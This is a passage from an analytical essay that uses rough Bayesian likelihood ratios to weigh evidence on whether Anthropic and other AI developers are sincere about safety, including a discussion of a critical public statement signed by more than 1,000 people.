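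Suppose an outsider combines the two lists using rough likelihood ratios. She gives the filters 2, the Pentagon refusal 1.4 and the reports 1.5, then the RSP rewrite 0.56, the essay and bill together 0.8, the letter 0.8 and the framework 0.9. The product is about 1.35, which raises a 50% chance of sincerity to 57%. These ratios are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If rivals' biological filters turned out to be just as strict, the ratio for Anthropic's filters would be 1 and the chance would fall to 40%. If the comparison supported a ratio of 3, the chance would be 67%. Outsiders could settle much of this by counting refusals, but they couldn't do the same for most of the other items.

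The rule about common causes also works in Anthropic's favor. A dislike of binding limits might explain the RSP rewrite, the framework and the bill. If so, the outsider shouldn't multiply the three ratios, and using only the lowest would put the chance at 65%.

### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. More than 1,000 people have signed, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

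A thousand signatures provide fewer than a thousand independent observations, because most of the signatories read the same public record. They also signed for different reasons. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, notes that the signatories include both Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics. Verdon's complaint is that Anthropic might impose safety requirements on everyone else. An outsider therefore can't tell from a signature which of the charges the signer believes.

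The branding charge concerns private benefits, so it weakens the evidence from Anthropic's public sacrifices. But it is little evidence that Anthropic is insincere, because a sincere company would also tell recruits and investors about its safety work. The signatories' better evidence on motive is the weakened pledges and the lobbying. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that the RSP rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But the rewrite and the leaked bill were already on Calvin's list, so an outsider who had scored them there would count them twice by scoring them again here. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) also describes Anthropic's record on legislation as more mixed than the signatories suggest.

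The charge that Anthropic's caution is self-serving is hardest to sustain in its dealings with investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned them that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic courted investors by claiming that its faster development was strengthening its leadership. A company that attracts investors by emphasizing speed is relying less on its reputation for caution. But Anthropic may stress speed to investors and caution to recruits.

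The rest of the statement is about danger, and an outsider could accept everything the signatories say about it without changing her estimate of Anthropic's motives. Whether Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI, and whether that is reckless, doesn't depend on why it is doing so. Sincerity could make the race worse. The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?* cites a former employee who says many of the staff believe they are building AI for the benefit of humanity and so think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power.

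Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, made an argument that does bear on motive. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he compared the conduct of Anthropic's leaders with their stated beliefs. They say that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, that nobody can stop the race and that they can run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that justifies taking part, but he thinks anyone who accepts the responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei turned to what Jacob Coxon had meant by resigning.

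Amodei has tried to change the circumstances by calling for evaluators, a slower pace and a power to block models, so the dispute is about how much more a sincere leader would do. Many sincere people would fail Soares's standard, because a developer willing to give up a great deal for safety might still not give up everything. An evasive answer on television is weak evidence of insincerity, since a chief executive ten weeks from a share offering has legal reasons to be careful whatever he believes.

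Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The National asked for comment on the statement. At the Nasdaq the next day, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that after Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Any developer could make either claim. Amodei's reply to Calvin four weeks earlier answers the signatories better, because it names specific decisions and admits some mistakes.

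### Why careful readers still disagree

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, Semafor's technology editor disagreed. Drawing on long experience of judging corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". People like Sacks and Albergotti start from different probabilities, and the same evidence can't quickly bring them to agree. The table gives the result for three starting probabilities, using the rough ratio from the two lists and the ratio for five independent acts.

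| Chance of sincerity beforehand | After evidence with a ratio of 1.35 | After evidence with a ratio of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 36% |
| 50% | 57% | 91% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

All three readers multiply their odds by the same number, so they agree about how strong the evidence is. The most sceptical would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds. A reader could reasonably start at 5% if they think few companies racing for trillions of dollars would accept a loss, or at 90% if they have known the founders for years.

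Readers who agree on how strong the evidence from each act is can still disagree on the strength of the combined evidence. In the earlier example of five acts, a reader who thinks 5% of insincere developers would follow a safety-branding strategy gets a joint ratio of 5.3, while a reader who thinks 25% would gets a ratio of 1.7. They could narrow this gap by looking for acts that a developer building a safety brand would have skipped.

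They may also agree on the probability that a developer is sincere but disagree about what to do. A 60% chance might be enough for a job applicant but far too low for a legislator deciding whether to let a company oversee itself. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but objects to the company because he thinks its existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

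### Records too thin to score

OpenAI's record is long enough to score. Its broken promise on computing power counts against it, and its training pauses count slightly in its favour. Its competitors are much harder for outsiders to judge. Meta's record has one delay of unknown length. Google withheld a chatbot, released a safety report late and took part in METR's pilot study, but an insincere developer might easily have done the same in each case.

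The former members of xAI's safety team have left, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk replied that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at his company. His opinion is revealing because he gains little by expressing it, but it doesn't show what xAI does when it has to choose between safety and money. The Chinese developers whose models now approach the American ones are even harder to judge, because few of their internal decisions become public.

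Suppose an outsider lists 12 decisions but can see how a company handled only two of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 2/3. Those two can't move a 50% estimate above 69% or below 31%, so she should stay close to her prior belief about such companies. She also shouldn't treat a lack of scandal as a good sign. Anthropic itself published the 26% figure that Calvin used against it, and a company that published no such figures would have given him less to list.
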